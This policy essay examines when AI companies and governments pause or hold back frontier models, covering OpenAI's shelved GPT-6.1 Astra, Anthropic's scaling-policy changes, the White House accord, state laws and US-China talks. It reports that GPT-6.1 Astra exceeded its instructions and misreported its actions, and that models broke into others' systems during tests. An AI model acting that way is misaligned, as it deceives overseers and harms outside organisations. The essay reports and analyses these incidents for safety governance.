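GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of test results stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and no one was known to have complained of being harmed by it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes exceeded its instructions and did not always report its actions accurately, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Mint links the problem to a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from continuing without permission.

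Shelving the model was easier because OpenAI could keep selling the original GPT-6 Astra. A company with nothing else to sell might have interpreted the same results more favorably.

The outcome also depends on which tests a company runs. OpenAI checked whether its models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task they were given. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of one set of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but a company that relied only on the first would be reassured and miss a reason to wait.

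Public incidents also mattered, but they did not stop every company. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its cases in September, four months after they happened and after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. No comparable pause by Google appears in the coverage, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from the company that autumn.

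One difference is that Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, spoke about the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI later admitted in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A complaint from outside the company may have made those signals harder to ignore, but the scale of the attack could explain OpenAI's reaction just as well.

The public record contains less evidence that fear of lawsuits slows companies. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. None of the companies' published explanations gives the risk of lawsuits as a reason for pausing, but a company would be unwise to publish that reason because an opponent could quote it in court.

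The evidence on whether staff can slow a race is mixed. Employees supported a slower pace in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, but no company has attributed a particular pause to it. KTVU says OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, while Jain spoke about test results. Both accounts could be right, since researchers run the tests.

Not all employees want humans to keep firm control of AI. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejects that idea and disputes the reporting.

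Staff can also influence companies they never join. When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is reporting his own success, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period for new models than Amodei recommends for the industry, and attributes the difference to investor pressure, a motive the company has not stated. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, and its shares soon fell below their initial price. Investors may well have wanted a shorter wait, but the timing alone cannot show that their pressure shortened it. Amodei calls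 Anthropic's measures experiments and says the company may lengthen the wait.

### Who gains from a slower frontier?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It proposed three steps, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Altman backed the call for a slower pace. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay of Muse AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

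Amodei does not want development to stop. He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), asked Congress for binding rules instead:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
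- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could hold back models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

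Amodei did not propose specific levels. He would leave them to a qualified agency, such as CAISI.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. This sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model would make research 20 per cent faster, waiting 14 days to use it would lose about three days of work at the old speed, and waiting 90 days would lose 18.

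Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted shared safety standards and an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Sacks is among those who argue that established companies would gain from a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that only companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would cope with the rules, so those companies would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also complained that Amodei's plan for controlling AI included no way to control the officials who would regulate it.

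Amodei can reply that his rules would cover only frontier developers, so most start-ups would not have to follow them. Anthropic is also slowing its own development. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Companies whose models already do much of their research, including Anthropic, would lose the most from a long waiting period.

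These replies weaken the charge but don't fully answer it. A start-up exempt from the rules today would have to meet them just as it became good enough to threaten Anthropic. A company might also accept a six-week delay now if it expected the resulting law to hold back competitors for years. Congress could reduce this danger by having an independent agency set the thresholds in public and limiting what that agency can demand. That would also address part of Le Pogam's complaint about unchecked regulators.

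Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the company races towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible behaviour. Competitors may copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers those practices inadequate.

### Brakes in government

Lutnick's June letter, the federal government's strongest intervention of 2026, took Fable offline for nearly three weeks but did not stop Anthropic from training models. In China, the CAC's clearance procedure does not cover training either. Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports may have slowed Chinese training more than any of its safety rules, though the limits were not meant for safety.

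State and local officials can slow frontier AI even if they have no view on a model's dangers. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Without power for a new building, a company cannot use the chips it planned to put there. Texas has unusual control over who can connect because most of the state is on its own electricity grid, which is largely outside federal regulation.

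This brake is slow and imprecise. It affects a hospital's data centre as well as an AI laboratory's, and it does not slow a training run in a building that already has power. Companies can also avoid it by building in another state or producing their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer continued the project outside the city limits.

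State laws can be more precise, since they can require companies to test models or report incidents. Amodei wants Congress to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. Many in Washington prefer a federal law that overrides state laws. Such a law would remove a source of restraint unless the federal rules were at least as strict.

### When others keep going

When a company pauses, it delays the frontier by the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose Anthropic would have finished the world's most capable model on 1 March, and Google would have matched it on 22 March. If Anthropic waits six weeks, Google still has a model that good on 22 March, so the pause delays the frontier by only three weeks. If Google had been ahead, Anthropic's pause would not have delayed the frontier at all.

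Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On those figures, all the American companies could pause for six weeks without falling behind China, but several consecutive pauses might use up the lead.

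The calculation assumes that competitors do not change their plans. A company might slow down a little if it was hurrying only because it feared Anthropic. Another that was about to give up might see an opportunity and spend more. Holding back a release can also slow competitors who would have trained their models on the new model's answers, but a delay in pretraining has this effect only after the date the model would have come out.

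Google had probably already trained most of the models it launched in the autumn, so those launches do not show that it sped up in response to the pauses. It could fill the gap the pauses left just by carrying on as planned.

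## When can a company's promise to hold back be believed?

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026, Google kept launching models. A company that promises to pause must expect its rivals to keep going.

Companies usually promise to hold back early on, when doing so requires little sacrifice. In 2023 no Anthropic model was close to the abilities that would have required a pause, so the company gave up very little by promising one, and the promise may have helped it win over researchers and officials. Years later, keeping the promise could mean letting a rival take the lead. By then the company has already had most of the benefit of making it, and the executives who must keep it may be able to change it.

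A simple calculation shows what would make them keep it. Let *G* be what a company would gain by breaking its promise, *L* what it would lose if others found out, and *p* the chance that they would. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise if:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a company could earn $500 million by breaking its promise and launching a model early, but would lose $2 billion in fines and customers if caught. It would then keep its promise only if the chance of being caught was above 25 per cent. But if it can rewrite the promise the day before the launch, it has nothing to hide and loses only some of its reputation.

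A promise is therefore more credible if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it, if breaking it would hurt the company, and if the company can't change the terms alone. A company may keep a promise that has none of these features, because executives also care about things other than money, but outsiders have less reason to count on it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. The original policy paired levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original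 policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

| Version | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
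| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for its most capable models no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pledge to pause disappeared, and the stronger future safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request outside reviews, but fewer employees would see the complete risk reports |

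Some of the smaller changes show how easily a company can adjust its own terms. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus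 4.6, which did much of what the threshold would have required.

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. The federal government had also not acted on AI safety as Anthropic had hoped. Finally, no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

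Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could trigger a very expensive pause.

Most of this was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals and no law required those rivals to pause. By 2026, a pause looked closer and more expensive, which is when a promise to pause is supposed to matter.

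GovAI's researchers at first disliked the change. They argued that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report in which the company admitted high risks and then justified a release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they concluded that it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

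Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise preferred that Anthropic break its promises openly rather than silently. He complained that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

I think GovAI is right that dropping the pledge removed little real restraint. But it also gave rivals and regulators evidence that similar pledges might be dropped, which will make the next one harder to believe, even if the company making it is sincere.

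Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Unlike many safety promises, the goal had a deadline and a measurable result, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

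Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
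- **Every close competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- **A competitor has one better safeguard.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is where a promise would be most valuable. This case is likely to be common, because leading American companies are often only weeks or months apart. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, and its pause in November 2026 shows that it can do so without a promise.

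An outside firm will check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, which is no substitute for an independent one. Any change to the policy needs approval from the board, which must first consult the Trust. The Trust cannot veto a change, although it elects most of the directors.

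The conditional promises may soon matter. Just before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll is a Swedish site whose articles are written by AI and checked by an editor, so the report needs better confirmation. If Anthropic has activated the part about automated research, it will have to decide whether its lead is large enough to require a delay.

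### If a rival goes first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made exceptions for careless rivals in their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Trigger | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements | It must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
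| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own | The clause sets none |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | It must invest in persuading the US government to regulate the risk |

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Google's. Google says that some protections do society little good unless everyone adopts them, so its own adoption may depend on what others do. Security against theft is one such protection, since guarding one model achieves little if thieves can steal another that is just as dangerous. But under this clause, Google decides how many other companies must adopt a protection before it is bound to do the same.

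OpenAI's conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own safeguards a long way and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst cuts, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announced a change only if they can find out that it made one.

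Even so, a promise to hold back if others do can be easier to believe than a promise to hold back whatever they do, because keeping it is less likely to leave the company behind its competitors. Arms-control treaties are conditional in the same way. But each company must be able to see how careful the others are. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about its competitors before one of its promises to delay applies, and it will rarely have that while they assess their own safety practices. Shared audits could provide the evidence.

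### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
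2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

A company with all four would be easier to trust than one whose executives judge their own safety work. But according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord does not name the auditors, specify what they should test, set penalties or put an agency in charge. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies do not have to publish the results either. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a friendly one, and the public might not know which was which.

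In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares the accord with agreements they negotiated with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the official points out that nobody can prove a company broke a promise phrased like that. The criticism is mostly fair, though the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends more firmly, saying the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

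The deadlines that the White House set in December made parts of the accord easier to check. Its wording, which CNA (2026) reports, is weakest for the board's review:

| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The companies "agreed" |
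| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" |

It is easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the December 31 deadline than whether the auditor does any good. An auditor hired that day would have only a month before the board committee meets, so the first review would probably rely mostly on what the company's own staff had found.

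The accord sets no formal penalty for breaking it and does not stop a company from withdrawing. The companies do know that Commerce can restrict their models, as it did with Fable. That gives them a reason to please the White House, but only a weak reason to keep this promise, because officials could punish a company that had complied or forgive one that had not.

### Would securities law punish a broken promise?

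Kupor and other officials on Trump's AI task force say the accord is stronger than it looks. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight.

Audits can make lying riskier. The federal law against misleading investors covers private companies selling shares as well as listed ones. If a company told investors that its auditor had found no serious problems when the auditor had found several, shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission could sue. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $100 million to settle the commission's charges that it had presented misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it knew misuse had happened. An audit report would help prove such a case by showing what the company knew and when.

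Reports to the board matter more under corporate law than under securities law. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so their directors would be in a weaker legal position if they ignored a clear warning about a model.

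But these laws protect investors and the company, not the public. A company that truthfully announces that its model could help hackers and then releases it has not misled anyone. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague phrases such as "robust internal controls". In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, so a company that says nothing about a bad audit may be safe from that kind of suit.

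Investors suing for fraud must usually also show that they lost money, which tends to happen only after the share price falls. A regulator with the power to block a release can act before anyone is hurt. Securities law therefore gives companies a good reason to be honest about their precautions but a much weaker reason to take them. It may even lead a cautious company lawyer to ask for a narrower audit.

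### Which promises the law turns into duties

Several governments have gone further and made parts of the companies' safety frameworks compulsory.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | From when | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state attorney general | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
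| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

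California's law penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks or that make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out.

But the law lets each company write its own promise and sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. A company can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises separate from its legal duties. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and calls its separate Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might then be illegal only if Anthropic had also said something misleading.

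Unclear wording can weaken the duty further, and a company that drafts its own rules has little reason to clarify them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not required in this case.

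The state fines are also small. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at about eleven days of a company's revenue, or roughly $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. In Illinois, HB 3506, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a yearly outside audit of whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols. That would fill the largest gap in the California approach, which relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. Congress could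 override all such state laws, so the duties they create may not last.

Europe has the closest thing to a legally supported promise to hold back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own policy's pledge to pause, but it remained a signatory to the code, which contains a similar commitment.

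Under the code, companies still define acceptable risk for themselves, but they must explain their definition to the AI Office. The Commission can demand more safeguards or order a model off the European market. A company that rewrites its definition to suit a launch must defend the change to an authority that can fine it.

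## When can a government's promise to a rival government be believed?

No authority can fine the United States or China for breaking a promise, as the European Commission can fine a company. Each government therefore has to judge the other's promises partly by the other's domestic politics: who could block a deal, who would punish a leader for breaking it, and who would know if a leader did.

### Deals that pass at home

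The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other and must also win over the groups at home whose consent a deal needs, such as a legislature, an army or a powerful ministry. The deals that these groups would accept make up the country's win-set. Unless two governments' win-sets overlap, they cannot make a deal that both will carry out.

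Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how much access foreign inspectors should have to AI data centres, on a scale from 0 (no inspectors) to 10 (inspectors can see anything at any time). American leaders would accept anything from 3 to 9, but their legislature wants at least 7 because it expects China to cheat. China's negotiators would accept anything from 1 to 8, but its security bodies refuse anything above 5 because they expect inspectors to spy.

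| Whose consent the deal needs | Acceptable to the US | Acceptable to China | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders and negotiators only | 3–9 | 1–8 | 3–8 |
| The US legislature as well | 7–9 | 1–8 | 7–8 |
| China's security bodies as well | 3–9 | 1–5 | 3–5 |
| Everyone | 7–9 | 1–5 | None |

The two leaders could sincerely agree on 6, and the deal would still fail in both capitals. An observer who saw only their agreement would not expect that failure.

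The table also shows why a negotiator might welcome opposition at home. If only the American legislature has a veto, any deal must be at 7 or 8, close to the most that China's negotiators would accept. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Putnam built on it. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate their domestic opposition. Chinese diplomats can read congressional debates to check what Congress would accept, but Americans have no comparable record of what China's security bodies say to each other.

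Negotiators may be able to close the gap by changing what they negotiate about. A device that counted the chips in use without revealing what they were computing might reassure the legislature as much as access at level 7 would, and worry security officials no more than access at level 5. Foreign pressure can also help one side of an argument at home. Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. A faction in each government already wanted its country's measure but could not get it adopted until foreigners asked for it.

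### Why a hard deal can last longer

The people who can block a deal can also make it hard to abandon. In 1972 the US Senate approved the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles by 88 votes to 2. In 1985 President Reagan's officials claimed that the treaty allowed tests of new space-based defences. Senator Sam Nunn objected that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty, and Congress refused to pay for tests that the stricter reading prohibited. A Soviet analyst who looked only at Reagan would have underestimated how much the treaty constrained the United States.

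Requiring legislators to approve a treaty makes a government's promise more believable only if they must also approve leaving it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and later presidents have left other treaties the same way. A law that Congress passes to carry out a treaty is more durable, because a president can't repeal it alone. An agreement that a president makes without Congress is the least durable. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

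A government's promise can hold without ratification. Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in 1979, and the Senate never approved it, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until 1986. Each still preferred the limits to a new build-up. Safeguards such as ratification matter mainly when one side has stopped benefiting from the promise, which could happen quickly in AI if one country took a large lead.

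### Punishment at home

A leader who breaks a public promise may also lose political support. James Fearon, another American political scientist, developed this idea, known as audience costs, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), though he was writing about threats rather than promises. If a president publicly threatens war and then backs down, opponents can accuse him of humiliating the country. A rival should therefore take a public threat more seriously than a private one. Fearon expected democracies to be better at making believable threats because their voters can remove a leader.

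The same reasoning can apply to promises. Suppose a leader gains 5 points if a rival believes his promise to limit AI training, but loses 8 points of support at home if he breaks it. A leader who planned to cheat would lose 3 points overall, so only a leader who meant to keep the promise would make it, and the rival could believe him. If breaking the promise lost him only 3 points of support, a leader who planned to cheat would gain 2 points overall, and the rival could learn nothing from the promise. Secrecy also makes a government's promise less believable, as it does a company's, because a leader who thinks he can cheat undetected expects to lose less support.

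Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats, though they don't face free elections, still answer to party leaders and generals who could remove them. This makes an autocrat's threats credible abroad only if these elites can act together, disapprove of backing down, and are visible enough for foreigners to know that the leader fears them. Weeks measured credibility by how often a threatened country responded with threats or force of its own. By this measure, threats from one-party states were about as credible as those from democracies, while threats from dictators who had concentrated power in their own hands were less credible.

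By Weeks's standard, China's promises may have become less credible under Xi. If Shirk is right that Xi has returned the country to personalistic rule, he can make a deal faster than his predecessors could, but fewer colleagues can punish him for breaking it.

The Chinese public can also be an audience. Jessica Chen Weiss showed in a 2013 article how Beijing used street protests as a signal. It let crowds gather after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which made compromise harder, and it prevented protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. But these protests make it politically risky to give in to foreigners, and crowds in Beijing seem unlikely to demand that Xi honour a promise to Washington about AI.

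Historians and political scientists have struggled to find clear cases of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers for *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little sign that audience costs had decided the outcome of any of them.

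Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid making promises they might have to break, so the punishment should be rare. In surveys by Michael Tomz, Americans thought worse of an imaginary president who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But a survey cannot show whether foreign governments notice this disapproval. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that people are more forgiving if the president says new information changed his mind. AI would give a president plenty of new information to cite, since a better Chinese model might appear in any month.

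Audience costs, the political penalties leaders face at home for breaking public promises, do little to support an AI agreement with China, because many American voters might reward a president for breaking it. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after meeting Xi in November 2026 and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". His critics could attack him for keeping the commitment to guardrails as easily as for dropping it.

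### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Nobody can punish a leader for a breach they don't know about. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors, but the treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders expanded their germ weapons programme after signing it. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines, and used it to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

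Soviet diplomats kept defending their country's record. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe secrecy so strict that many officials who dealt with the Biological Weapons Convention didn't know their country was violating it. Many Biopreparat workers knew only a small part of its work, and managers gave them cover stories about vaccines or defence.

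In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Better evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet government in 1990, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

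Top Soviet leaders had approved the programme, so the army was not acting on its own. But a Western negotiator who judged Soviet intentions by the sincerity of Soviet diplomats would have been misled, because many of them were sincere. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to send diplomats who don't know about the plan.

Fear of American cheating helped sustain the Soviet germ weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly making germ weapons until he visited American sites in December 1991. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit suspicious sites, but its military never let them into its own laboratories. Much like the Chinese negotiators in the example, Yeltsin's government had agreed to more inspection than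 the military would allow.

Cheating on an AI agreement could be just as hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A state could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, as Biopreparat hid weapons work in plants that could make vaccines. The state would have some trouble hiding the data centre itself, because it needs a great deal of electricity and many thousands of scarce chips. Satellites can photograph the building but can't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have even less to see from outside if the promise were about the internal deployment of models.

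### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

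The Geneva channel and the envoy's position both lapsed after Trump replaced Biden. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of participants, who were diplomats and White House staff rather than people from bodies with technical skill and power over frontier models. CAISI's survival through the same transition, though under a new name, gives this explanation some support. But a new president might have closed even an expert channel if he associated it with his predecessor. No legislature had approved the talks, so they could end without anyone's agreement.

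The Lima statement was easier to make than most AI promises, because neither president wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. It may still have some value. Rendall and colleagues note that automation might appeal to a country afraid of falling behind, and that the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand". But the statement came with no inspections to show whether either country was building such a system.

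Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026, but their governments have described the results differently.

| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No parallel announcement by mid-year | An AI dialogue, presented as a formal result of the summit |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for AI incidents |
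| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI must not carry out major military actions by itself | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

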